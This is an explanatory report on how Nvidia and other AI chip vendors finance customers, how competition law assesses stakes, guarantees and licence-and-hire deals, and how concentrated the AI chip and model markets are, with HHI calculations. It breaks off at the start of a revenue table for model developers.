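# How chip vendors' investments, acquisitions and software lock-in affect competition in AI

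## Who sells what to whom in AI, and how competition law assesses it

Vendor financing is money or credit from a seller that helps a buyer pay for the seller's goods. In the AI industry, the sellers are chip vendors, which sell AI chips, as Nvidia and AMD do, or rent out access to chips they designed, as Google and Amazon do. Nvidia, the largest of them, buys shares in its own customers, guarantees some of their debts and leases, and acquires companies whose software or designs other firms depend on. Critics say these deals increase market concentration, the degree to which a few firms make most of the sales in a market. Defenders say the deals pay for computing capacity and new companies that nobody else would fund.

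### One dollar through the supply chain

Subscribers to ChatGPT or Claude pay a model developer, a company that trains large AI models and sells access to them. OpenAI and Anthropic are the best known. Developers spend part of this money on staff and data, and much of the rest on computing, because they need chips to train a model and to run it each time it answers a question, a step called inference. They mostly rent these chips from large cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google) or from neoclouds such as CoreWeave, newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips.

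The cloud company pays for buildings and electricity, and buys chips from a chip vendor. Nvidia and AMD design chips but rely on manufacturers such as TSMC in Taiwan to make them, according to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The vendor pays for this manufacturing and for advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit. It also pays the makers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The vendor keeps the rest of its chip revenue as its margin, and a large margin allows it to finance customers.

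Google designs chips, rents them out through its own cloud and trains its own Gemini models, so revenue from a Gemini subscription can pay for the model, the cloud service and the chip design without leaving the company. Amazon and Microsoft also design chips, run clouds and develop models. A developer that rents computing power from these companies is buying from a rival, which in some cases is also a shareholder in the developer.

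Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration at each layer of the AI supply chain on one scale and found it modest in cloud computing and in the use of models, but extreme further upstream. Three firms supply essentially all high-bandwidth memory, one firm does close to ninety percent of advanced packaging, and a single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. More spending on chips therefore does not always increase supply. When packaging or memory runs short, a customer funded by a chip vendor may instead get chips that would have gone to another customer.

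### How a vendor puts capital into the chain

The forms differ in who loses money when things go wrong and in who gains a say over whom.

| Form | What the vendor does | Who bears the risk | Who gains control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Buys part of a customer, usually a minority stake, which is too small to give outright control | The vendor, up to the price it paid | Other owners keep control; the vendor may get votes, a board seat or a right to be consulted |
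| Loan | Lends cash, or delivers chips now and takes payment later | The vendor, less what it recovers from collateral | The vendor gets no votes, but loan terms can restrict the customer |
| Guarantee (backstop) | Promises to pay the customer's lease or debt, or to rent its unsold capacity, if the customer cannot | The vendor, in place of the landlord or lender | Nobody, through ownership; the contract may give the vendor influence |
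| Warrant | Gives the customer a right to buy the vendor's own shares at a fixed price, often only after set conditions are met | The vendor's existing shareholders, whose portion of the company shrinks | The customer gains a stake in the vendor |
| Purchase | Buys the whole company | The vendor | The vendor |
| Licence-and-hire deal | Licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leaders without buying the start-up | The vendor, for the fee; the start-up's remaining staff, for their jobs | The vendor gains the people and the technology; the start-up stays formally independent |

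A warrant can also run the other way, from customer to vendor, and then it works like a delayed purchase of shares.

Vendor financing becomes circular financing when much or all of the money returns to the seller as sales revenue. FTC staff studied three partnerships (Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic) and found that the developers had to spend a large portion of the investment on their partner's cloud. The staff suggested that investors might use this requirement to limit their potential losses.

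In a hypothetical example, a vendor buys $100 million of a customer's shares, and the customer spends $60 million of it on the vendor's chips, which cost $20 million to make. The vendor's net outlay is 100 − 60 + 20, or $60 million, so it loses $60 million rather than $100 million if the shares become worthless. But this holds only if the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. In a shortage, another buyer would have paid the same $60 million, so the vendor would lose the full $100 million. Whether the sale would have happened anyway also matters to outsiders trying to judge demand. Open Magazine's *Nvidia's AI Financing Deals May Face Tighter US Scrutiny Over Financial Stability* (2026) notes that such deals are not necessarily improper, but purchases made with a supplier's money do not show that the buyers earn enough to keep buying.

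Guarantees are harder to see because no cash moves at the start. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, counted more than $1 trillion of signed leases that had not yet begun, and more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contracts that oblige a buyer to pay even if it doesn't use the goods. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reports that these sums cover seven companies, including Nvidia, and that the Fed warned against comparing them directly with debt. The total is a maximum, but the leases and purchase contracts commit the companies to pay; only the guarantees depend on a later event, such as a fall in the value of the asset they cover. Chip vendors often guarantee the resale value of chips that a customer pledges as collateral, according to 樊 (2026) in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese-language summary of the Fed's findings.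 The vendor often holds shares in the same customer. The law firm Quinn Emanuel observes that such financing structures frequently separate economic risk from operational control, which causes much of the legal difficulty.

### Markets, shares and the HHI

In competition law, a market is a set of products that buyers treat as close substitutes. Agencies often test a proposed market by asking whether a single firm that controlled every product in it could profitably raise prices by a small, lasting amount, commonly 5 percent. If so many buyers would switch to other products that the increase would be unprofitable, the market is defined too narrowly. A firm's market share is its portion of sales within the market, so the choice of boundary can decide a case. In January 2025, FTC staff reported that customers could rent but not buy the chips designed by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Excluding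 these rental-only chips from the market makes Nvidia's share larger.

The standard measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, the sum of the squared percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of firms' market shares. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, it is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same figure, here about 3.3. If the two smallest firms merge, the shares become 40, 30 and 30 percent and the index rises to 3,400. The increase is always twice the product of the merging firms' shares.

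US agencies call a market highly concentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is above 1,800, and they presume that a merger in such a market harms competition if it adds more than 100 points. The presumption comes from the 2023 Merger Guidelines, which returned the threshold to its pre-2010 level (Quillian and Nabili, 2025, *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines*). The guidelines do not bind courts, but they remained in place after the change of administration, and Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* describes them as still shaping merger review.

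A high HHI does not prove market power, which is the ability to profitably keep prices above the competitive level. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers.

A larger limitation of the HHI is that it does not immediately reflect most chip vendors' investments in their customers, because these are vertical. A horizontal merger joins competitors and changes the HHI at once, whereas a vertical merger joins a supplier and a customer in different markets and leaves the shares in both unchanged on the day it closes. Any effect on the index comes later.

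The main worry about vertical deals is foreclosure, conduct that denies rivals the supplies or customers they need to compete. JD Supra's *What Do the Guidelines Say?* gives the example of a headphone maker that buys the only manufacturer of Bluetooth chips and could then stop supplying other headphone makers. A chip vendor with power over a customer can also keep rival vendors from selling to that customer, for instance through exclusive dealing, which bars a trading partner from dealing with rivals or penalises it for doing so.

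A minority stake in an AI developer gives a chip vendor only a weak motive to cut off supplies to that developer's rivals. If a vendor earns $40 on each chip and owns a tenth of developer A, refusing to sell a chip to developer B loses it $40, and A's profit must rise by more than $400 for the vendor to come out ahead. In a shortage, however, the vendor can sell the same chip to A at the same price, so favouring A costs it nothing.

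Vertical deals can also lower prices. Suppose buyers take 10 − P units at price P and production costs nothing. A single integrated monopolist charges 5. If one monopolist supplies another, the supplier charges 5, the reseller adds its own markup, and buyers pay 7.5. A full merger removes the extra markup, but if the supplier takes only a 10 percent stake in the reseller, it lowers its price slightly and buyers still pay about 7.37. Defenders of minority stakes therefore have to base most of their case on other benefits, chiefly the financing itself.

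### The legal tests

In the United States, section 7 of the Clayton Act bars acquisitions of shares or assets whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". Because the section says "may", the government can act on probable harm. According to a PYMNTS column (2024), the agencies reviewing vertical mergers look for monopoly power over an input that rivals need, and they generally infer it from a market share above 50 percent. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, including exclusive dealing that closes off enough of the market. Section 2 prohibits gaining or keeping a monopoly by means other than a better product or superior skill, but a company does not break the law just by being large.

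A separate statute, the Hart-Scott-Rodino (HSR) Act, requires companies to notify the FTC and the Department of Justice before closing a large acquisition, and then to wait, normally for 30 days. Since 17 February 2026, the basic threshold has been $133.9 million (PolicyRisk, *Merger Rules Updated*). The agencies can also challenge deals that did not require notification.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, except those whose benefits outweigh the harm, and Article 102 prohibits abuse of a dominant position. The EU Merger Regulation applies only where a deal brings a lasting change of control and the companies' turnover is large enough. Under it, the European Commission can block a deal that would significantly impede effective competition.

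Britain sets a lower bar for review. Its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can examine a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, provided the companies also meet thresholds of size or share. A holding above 25 percent of the votes usually gives that influence. The CMA may also examine holdings of 15 percent or more, and smaller ones if board seats or commercial dependence add to the investor's influence.

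### Why stakes, guarantees and licences fit merger law badly

Lawmakers wrote merger control for the moment when one company takes over another. Vendor capital often buys influence without that moment.

American law can, in principle, apply to minority stakes. In 1957 the Supreme Court held that du Pont's 23 percent stake in General Motors violated section 7 because it gave du Pont an edge over rivals in selling paint and fabric to the carmaker. Like Nvidia, du Pont was a supplier that held shares in a customer. But section 7 exempts shares that a buyer holds solely for investment and does not use to lessen competition. The HSR Act requires no notice for passive holdings of up to 10 percent of the votes, or for any purchase of non-voting shares. The FTC staff cited press reports that Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic.

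The European Commission can review an investment as a merger only if the investor gains lasting control of the company. In January 2024 the Commission said it was checking whether Microsoft's investment in OpenAI qualified, and later that year it concluded that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control. The Commission can still apply Articles 101 and 102 in such a case, but it needs evidence of a harmful agreement or of abuse of a dominant position.

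Section 7 of the Clayton Act does not apply to a guarantee, because a guarantee transfers neither shares nor assets. But if no bank will lend to a customer without the guarantee, it may bind that customer more tightly than a 5 percent stake would. The agencies must then rely on the Sherman Act, which requires them to prove a restraint or a monopoly and does not let them rely on a forecast of harm.

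Licence-and-hire deals split an acquisition into parts that look ordinary on their own. A non-exclusive licence generally doesn't count as the purchase of an asset, though an exclusive one can, and hiring people is not an acquisition. But in 2024 the CMA treated Microsoft's hiring of most of the staff at the start-up Inflection, together with a licence, as a merger it could review, and then cleared the deal.

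US policy on these arrangements was still unsettled in 2026. In February the two agencies asked for comments on new guidance for collaborations between competitors, including on joint licensing and conditional dealing, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026). The FTC's partnership study is of limited help. It describes the contracts from the companies' own documents, but Commissioner Holyoak dissented from its section on how the partnerships might affect competition. Much of the pressure in late 2026 came from concern about debt. Open Magazine reports that unnamed executives in Taiwan's chip industry expected Washington to demand more disclosure of Nvidia's financing to protect financial stability. Competition officials were looking at the inputs to AI, and on 4 December the French authorities hosted a G7 summit on them in Paris, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's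 *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Two hypotheses

One view is that chip vendors' investments in their customers entrench the leading vendor. Dayen (2026), in *The Bank of Nvidia*, likens chip purchases to bank deposits that Nvidia then lends against. A vendor with large margins can outbid smaller rivals for customers' loyalty. Each data centre it funds also adds to the software written for its chips, which raises the switching cost, meaning what a customer must spend or give up to move to another supplier. Investing can also protect prices, because it lets the vendor help one buyer without cutting the list price for all of them. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia deliberately kept GPU prices high through circular financing deals, report claims*, Nvidia did this deliberately. The article is a second-hand account of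 a Wall Street Journal profile of Colette Kress, who was briefly Nvidia's interim chief executive in November 2026.

The opposing view is that vendors' money funds capacity and entry that would not otherwise exist. A bank may know little about a neocloud with a short history, while the vendor knows what the chips would fetch if the neocloud failed. This view partly fits the Fed's account, as Lichtenberg relays it, that companies with strong credit support projects with weaker credit. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) offers conditional theoretical support. In its model, computing subsidies make consumers better off when computing and data preparation are both cheap; when either is expensive, more price competition among the firms that build on AI models helps instead. The result applies only loosely to vendors' investments, because the subsidies are a policy tool, whereas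 a vendor's money comes with shares or purchase commitments attached.

A chip vendor's investments can make the cloud market less concentrated and the chip market more concentrated. Suppose three cloud companies have shares of 40, 35 and 25 percent, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, of 3,450. A chip vendor funds two neoclouds that buy only its chips, and each reaches 10 percent of the cloud market. The older companies shrink in proportion, to 32, 28 and 20 percent, and the HHI falls to 2,408. Suppose the vendor initially had 80 percent of chip sales and one rival had the rest, for an HHI of 6,800. If the older cloud companies keep buying 80 percent of their chips from the vendor, its share rises to 84 percent and the HHI for chips rises to 7,312.

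These figures would be the same whether the neoclouds took a fifth of the older companies' business or enlarged the whole market by a quarter. Buyers of computing are far better off if the market grew. Determining which happened requires knowing whether the neoclouds could have raised the money elsewhere and whether their chips would otherwise have gone to someone else.

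## How concentrated the market for AI chips is

Nvidia accounts for more than 90 percent of AI chip sales between companies. Its share falls to between 50 and 70 percent when measured across all AI computing capacity, including the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. US agencies would call either market highly concentrated. The choice of market still matters because it determines whether Nvidia's largest customers are counted as having an alternative to its chips.

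### Shares of revenue

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of it. No filing gives a market share, because calculating one requires every competitor's sales. Google and Amazon do not publish a value for the chips they make for themselves, so analysts estimate the missing figures.

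Peddie, in *AI processor sales are moving all the needles*, counted 108 companies making AI processors in 2025 and put the leader's share at 95 percent. The news site TheCCPress compares two other figures. The research firm TechInsights found that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million of the 3.85 million data centre graphics processing units (GPUs, the type of chip that Nvidia and AMD sell for AI) sold in 2023, or 98 percent. An estimate for 2025 gives Nvidia about 92 percent, but it includes some of the cloud companies' custom chips. Most of the difference may therefore come from counting different products, so it is weak evidence that Nvidia lost market share.

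Nvidia's share of revenue also overstates its share of computing, because Google pays less for its own chips, called TPUs, than Nvidia's customers pay for theirs. Google pays Broadcom, a chip company, to do the physical design and place the manufacturing orders. Suppose Google and an Nvidia customer each install one equally fast chip that costs $10,000 to make. Nvidia, with a gross margin of 75 percent, charges $40,000, while Broadcom charges Google, say, $20,000. Nvidia then gets two-thirds of the revenue for half of the computing.

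### Shares of computing capacity

The research group Epoch AI avoids this problem in *AI Chip Sales* by counting chips and weighting them by speed. It divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million "H100-equivalents". Real workloads often fall short of the peak speed in a chip's specifications.

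Counting the chips is harder and requires estimates. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales divides Nvidia's reported revenue from computing products by estimated prices. For TPUs, it uses Broadcom's revenue and a price estimated from component costs. Amazon's figures rest mainly on one company disclosure about its Trainium2 chip, and Huawei's on outside analysts. Most of the 90 percent confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures, which it could check against numbers disclosed by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. It estimated that Nvidia had shipped 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell generation through October 2025. Huang's figures, which exclude China, were 4 million and 3 million.

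Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Google's TPUs, at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, made up a fifth of that. Nvidia's share can be roughly estimated from Huang's figures of 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells. A Blackwell chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so these come to 11.5 million H100-equivalents, or 58 percent of the total. Adding two more months of shipments, older chips and sales to China brings the share to between 60 and 70 percent. Amazon, AMD and Huawei chips made up most of the rest.

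These figures describe the chips already installed. Competition agencies usually look at sales over a period, and in this industry those can change a lot in a year. Nvidia's data centre revenue was $89.0 billion in the quarter to July 2026, before its Vera Rubin chips arrived. Subtracting about 18 percent for networking equipment and dividing by Epoch's price range for the latest Blackwell chip, $38,000 to $49,000, gives around 1.7 million chips, or 4.2 million H100-equivalents. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments.

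Amazon's volume is the least certain figure. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, told investors in September that Google's TPU business was twice the size of its nearest cloud rival's, according to ServerNews' *Google опережает ближайшего конкурента по продажам ИИ-ускорителей вдвое* (2026). Kurian is a competitor and was describing the size of a business, not chip volume, so the figure of 1 million H100-equivalents for Amazon is only a guess. If AMD and the Chinese vendors supplied another tenth of the total, Nvidia's share of new capacity in mid-2026 was about 53 percent. Using the previous quarter's TPU figure and scaling Amazon's down to match gives about 65 percent.

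### The HHI

At a 92 percent share, Nvidia alone contributes 92² = 8,464 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The other 8 percent can add at most 64 points, and only if a single rival has all of it, so the index barely depends on how the other firms divide it.

| Market | Measure | Nvidia's share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre GPUs | Units shipped, 2023 | 98% | About 9,540 |
| AI processors, per Peddie | Market share, 2025 | 95% | 9,025 to 9,050 |
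| GPUs and some custom chips, per TheCCPress | Estimated share, 2025 | 92% | 8,464 to 8,528 |
| All AI chips, including those for own use | Capacity installed by the end of 2025 | 60 to 70% | About 4,100 to 5,300 |
| All AI chips, including those for own use | Capacity shipped per quarter, mid-2026 | 53 to 65% | About 3,600 to 4,500 |

The last two rows are rough calculations from Epoch's estimates and the assumptions above, but both values are at least twice the US threshold of 1,800 points for a highly concentrated market. The index could fall below that threshold only if Nvidia's share fell below about 42 percent, the square root of 1,800.

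With a 53 percent share, Nvidia would exceed the guidelines' 100-point limit for mergers by buying a chip vendor with just 1 percent of the market, since that would add 2 × 53 × 1 = 106 points. Nearly any purchase of an established rival would therefore be presumed harmful, even under the market definition most favourable to Nvidia.

### Which chips belong in the market

The case for leaving out cloud companies' rental-only chips when measuring concentration has weakened since early 2025. *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (Parekh, 2026) reports that within two days in late October 2026, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs and Oracle became the first major cloud outside Google to offer them. Anthropic's filing for a share listing, published in the same two days, showed roughly $400 billion of computing commitments tied to TPUs.

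The agencies' 5 percent price test also gives some support for defining the market more widely. Suppose a chip sells for $100 and costs $25 to make, for a profit of $75. At $105 the profit is $80, so the increase is profitable only if the seller keeps more than 75/80 of its sales, which means losing less than 6.25 percent. Large cloud companies account for more than half of Nvidia's data centre revenue, and if they moved about a ninth of their purchases to their own chips, the increase would be unprofitable.

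Nvidia's high margin also suggests the opposite, that a small price increase would drive few customers away. If many would leave, Nvidia would probably have earned more by charging less. Customers may stay because leaving means rewriting software built on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Testing how customers respond to a price increase works badly in a shortage, since another buyer takes any chip that a departing customer gives up.

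Training and inference could also be separate markets. The same chip can often do both, which is a reason to treat them as one market, and vendors do not report sales by use. But a chip's speed at one does not translate directly into speed at the other. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A vendor's share of H100-equivalents may therefore differ a good deal from its share of inference. As an invented example, if training used 40 percent of all capacity, Nvidia could have 80 percent of training, 50 percent of inference and 62 percent overall. Regulators who reviewed a merger using only the overall share would then underestimate concentration in training.

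China is easier to separate, because export controls have divided supply. According to Epoch, Chinese customers provided 19 percent of Nvidia's data centre sales before US rules tightened in October 2023, and about 13 percent in 2024. Nvidia's shipments of Hopper chips to China came to less than 1 percent in the quarter to July 2026, according to its *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, and its forecasts assume no sales of data centre computing products there. Chinese buyers depend increasingly on domestic vendors such as Huawei and Cambricon. Leaving those vendors out raises Nvidia's share elsewhere only slightly. If they supplied 5 percent of world capacity, a 60 percent share would become 63 percent. Nvidia's presence in China is larger than its reported sales imply, because some chips are smuggled into the mainland, a number that Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership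 does not model.

### Margins

Gross margin, the part of revenue left after the cost of making the goods, is more direct evidence than market share of whether customers have enough choice to hold prices down. Market share measures only how sales are divided among vendors.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | $18.1 billion | 75% (adjusted) |
| October 2024 | $35.1 billion | 74.6% |
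| April 2025 | $44.1 billion | 60.5% |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 73.4% |
| July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 75.0% |
| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 74.8% |
| January 2027 (forecast) | $130 billion | 71 to 72% |

The 2023 figures come from Morningstar's *Nvidia earnings predictably outstanding results* and the others from Nvidia's results, including Nvidia (2025) for the October 2025 quarter. The drop in April 2025 largely reflects a $4.5 billion charge and had little to do with competition. Nvidia took the charge for the H20, a chip for the Chinese market that the US government had just barred from export.

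Nvidia's revenue grew more than sixfold in three years, while its gross margin hardly changed. Competition normally pushes prices towards costs as a market grows and rivals enter. A high gross margin doesn't prove that profits are excessive, because it is calculated before research spending. But Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research, were only $9.2 billion in the October 2026 quarter, leaving an operating profit of $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue.

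Nvidia's forecast margin of 71 to 72 percent, which secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists from the company's filing, would be the lowest since the H20 charge. But the margin can fall without Nvidia losing its power over prices. Suppose a chip sells for $40,000 and costs $10,000 to make. If more expensive memory adds $2,000 to the cost and Nvidia raises the price by the same amount, its profit is still $30,000, but its margin falls from 75 to 71.4 percent. To keep the margin at 75 percent, Nvidia would have to raise the price by $4 for each extra $1 of cost. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* reports that customers have already received notice of price increases above 15 percent on some AI servers because of memory costs. Next year's prices will be the test of Nvidia's pricing power. Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates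 $20 billion* (2026) reports that rising costs prompted the company to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028, which ends in January 2028.

### A small number of large customers

Three direct customers accounted for 16, 15 and 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the first half of fiscal 2027, according to EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026), which cites the company's filing. Together they accounted for 44 percent, or about $78 billion. Nvidia did not name them, and they may not be the companies that use the chips, because manufacturers such as Dell and Supermicro buy many of the GPUs and build them into servers for others.

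Revenue by type of customer is a better guide to who the final users are. Hyperscalers, the companies with the largest data centres, accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56 percent, of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the October 2026 quarter. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest US hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

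Hyperscalers buy enough chips to bargain with Nvidia, and some also design their own. But Nvidia's sales to other customers are growing faster. Its revenue from neoclouds, industrial companies and other enterprises nearly tripled in a year to $47.5 billion, while hyperscale revenue rose by about 70 percent. The two groups overlap, since Nvidia attributes part of the growth to hyperscalers that rent from neoclouds. Most neoclouds don't design their own chips, so Nvidia gains bargaining power when orders move to them from hyperscalers. This gives Nvidia a commercial reason to help neoclouds grow, apart from any return on its investments in them.

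### Whether rivals are gaining

Nvidia's rivals had to grow very fast in 2026 just to keep their market share. Nvidia's data centre revenue rose by 110 percent in a year. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or 26 percent a quarter.

Google's TPU shipments doubled in a quarter, easily beating that pace. The number of chips rose by about 65 percent, and a shift to more powerful models accounts for the rest. A quarter in which a new generation arrives can exaggerate a trend, and Nvidia's new generation, Vera Rubin, followed with $20 billion of sales by October. Google also started far behind Nvidia in chip revenue. Parekh relays one analyst's estimate that TPU sales will reach $138 billion in 2028. Nvidia expects its own revenue to grow by about 75 percent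 in fiscal 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). That implies revenue of around $740 billion, more than five times the TPU estimate and about a year earlier.

クラウド Watch's *GoogleとAWSがカスタムAIチップの提供を拡大 NVIDIA一強は崩れるか* (2026) reports that Amazon is widening access to Trainium, its own AI chip, but Amazon still buys heavily from Nvidia. Nvidia announced on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that Amazon's cloud business would install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. Having its own chip has not ended Amazon's reliance on Nvidia, though this doesn't show that Trainium is failing, since a company short of computing power buys whatever it can get.

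The evidence that AMD is gaining is weaker. If the 92 percent estimate for 2025 is about right, AMD had less than 8 percent of the market, since the remainder also includes custom chips. Epoch's estimates of who buys AMD's chips rely mainly on 2024 data, in which Meta and Microsoft account for most sales. AMD has since offered large customers warrants on its shares in return for orders, so some of its growth will come at a cost to its shareholders that revenue figures do not show.

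### Bottlenecks upstream

Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), updated in November, describes demand for AI chips as still exceeding supply. During a shortage, a vendor's market share depends partly on how many chips it can get made. Nearly all AI chip designers compete for the same few suppliers of manufacturing, packaging and high-bandwidth memory.

Memory was the tightest of these in 2026. Each new generation of chips carries more of it. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes against the H100's 80, and the B300 has about 100 gigabytes more than the B200. At $10 to $20 a gigabyte, the B300's extra memory adds $1,000 to $2,000 to the cost of making the chip, which Epoch estimates was about $6,400 for the B200. The price of memory has since risen. CFO Dive reports that Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, spoke of "extreme pricing conditions" and said the AI build-out was causing much of the scarcity.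 Nvidia expects the shortage to last through the end of fiscal 2028, according to CIO Dive.

Nvidia responded by reserving supply. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July, mainly for memory, and to $390 billion in October. That would cover more than three years of Nvidia's manufacturing costs at the October quarter's rate, but the company would use it up sooner if it grows as planned.

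Such commitments can protect a company's lead even if it doesn't intend to exclude rivals. A memory maker has to decide whether to build a factory years before it can sell the output, so it prefers customers whose promises to buy are credible. Nvidia, with $56.6 billion of cash and securities in July, can make larger promises than a start-up or even AMD. Suppose there is enough memory for 100 chips a month and Nvidia has reserved enough for 80. A rival with a better chip can sell no more than 20, even if buyers want 50. Outsiders who see its 20 percent share of sales may conclude that customers prefer Nvidia.

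Nvidia's reservations may be benign if they pay for factories that nobody would otherwise build, since that would eventually mean more memory for everyone. The published totals don't show whether this is happening, because they don't separate new capacity from existing output that rivals can no longer buy. Broadcom could not have doubled its shipments of Google's TPUs without memory and packaging, which suggests that Nvidia has not locked up supply. But Google is one of the few companies that can match Nvidia's commitments, so its success is weak evidence that a small chip designer could get the same supplies.

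The reservations would be hard to challenge under US law. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), which concerned a sawmill owner accused of overpaying for logs to deprive a competitor of them, the Supreme Court held that the plaintiff must show that the overbidding led the buyer to sell its own products below cost. A company with a 75 percent gross margin sells far above cost. A contract that barred a memory maker from supplying Nvidia's rivals would be easier to challenge, because courts could treat it as exclusive dealing.

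### Better products in a growing market

Nvidia's defenders reply that its share is high because its chips work better, and that a market growing this fast leaves room for anyone with a good alternative. The falling price of computing power gives this argument some support. Epoch estimates that an H100 cost about $30,700 in 2023. The latest Blackwell chips cost between $38,000 and $49,000 but provide about 2.5 times the computing power, so the equivalent of one H100 now costs $15,000 to $20,000. That is between a third and a half less than three years earlier.

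Falling prices alone do not show that competition was forcing Nvidia to cut them, because even a monopolist lowers prices when its costs fall, since it can then sell more at a profit. If the price of computing power fell by nearly half while Nvidia's margin stayed around 75 percent, then its cost per unit fell by the same proportion. Customers received part of the savings, and Nvidia still charged about four times its cost.

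Rapid growth is a stronger reason to doubt that current market shares will last. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the world's total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, more than two-thirds of all capacity is less than a year old, so a vendor that wins the new orders can quickly overturn those shares. Nvidia therefore can't rely on the chips it sold in 2023 to keep its share, but the software that customers wrote for those chips still helps it, as does the memory it has reserved through fiscal 2029.

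Quality, scarce supply and switching costs all raise Nvidia's share, but the 2026 figures do not show how much each contributes. This should become clearer when the memory shortage ends. If Nvidia's margin falls once rivals can make as many chips as they can sell, scarcity was keeping it high. If the margin stays near 75 percent when comparable chips are freely available, switching costs are the more likely explanation.

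Large customers have more alternatives to Nvidia than small ones. Companies that have committed to TPUs on a large scale, such as Anthropic, can spread the cost of adapting their software over billions of dollars of computing. A neocloud or a mid-sized company usually can't, so the market it faces may be nearly as concentrated as the 92 percent figure implies. American antitrust agencies can define a separate market around customers whom a seller can charge more than it charges others. Under that approach, Nvidia could face real competition for its largest customers and very little for the rest.

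## How concentrated the market for AI models is

On a rough estimate, Anthropic and OpenAI earned about five-sixths of all revenue from AI models in the third quarter of 2026. That gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 3,900. The index for AI chips is similar when it includes Google's and Amazon's own designs, and more than twice as high when it covers only chips sold between companies. Customers can easily switch models, and the technical lead has changed hands several times since late 2025. But a new developer needs billions of dollars and a large supply of scarce chips before it can sell a model.

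### Revenue and the HHI

Anthropic's figures are more reliable than OpenAI's because the company had to publish its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) cites a later filing that gives a run rate, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, of about $81 billion at the end of October. OpenAI's figures come from the press. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* relies on an unnamed person familiar with what the company told investors. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at about $17 billion.

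Quarterly revenue is safer to compare than run rates. In October, OpenAI gave a run rate of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

Google does not disclose its revenue from models. Its cloud business had revenue of $30.7 billion in the quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), but this includes storage and rented computing, some of it rented by Anthropic. The table uses assumed model revenue of $3 billion for Google and $2 billion for all other developers combined. The second figure is fairly generous, because every other company that mainly develops models had revenue at a rate below $1 billion a year in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*.

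| Developer | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Share | Points added to the HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
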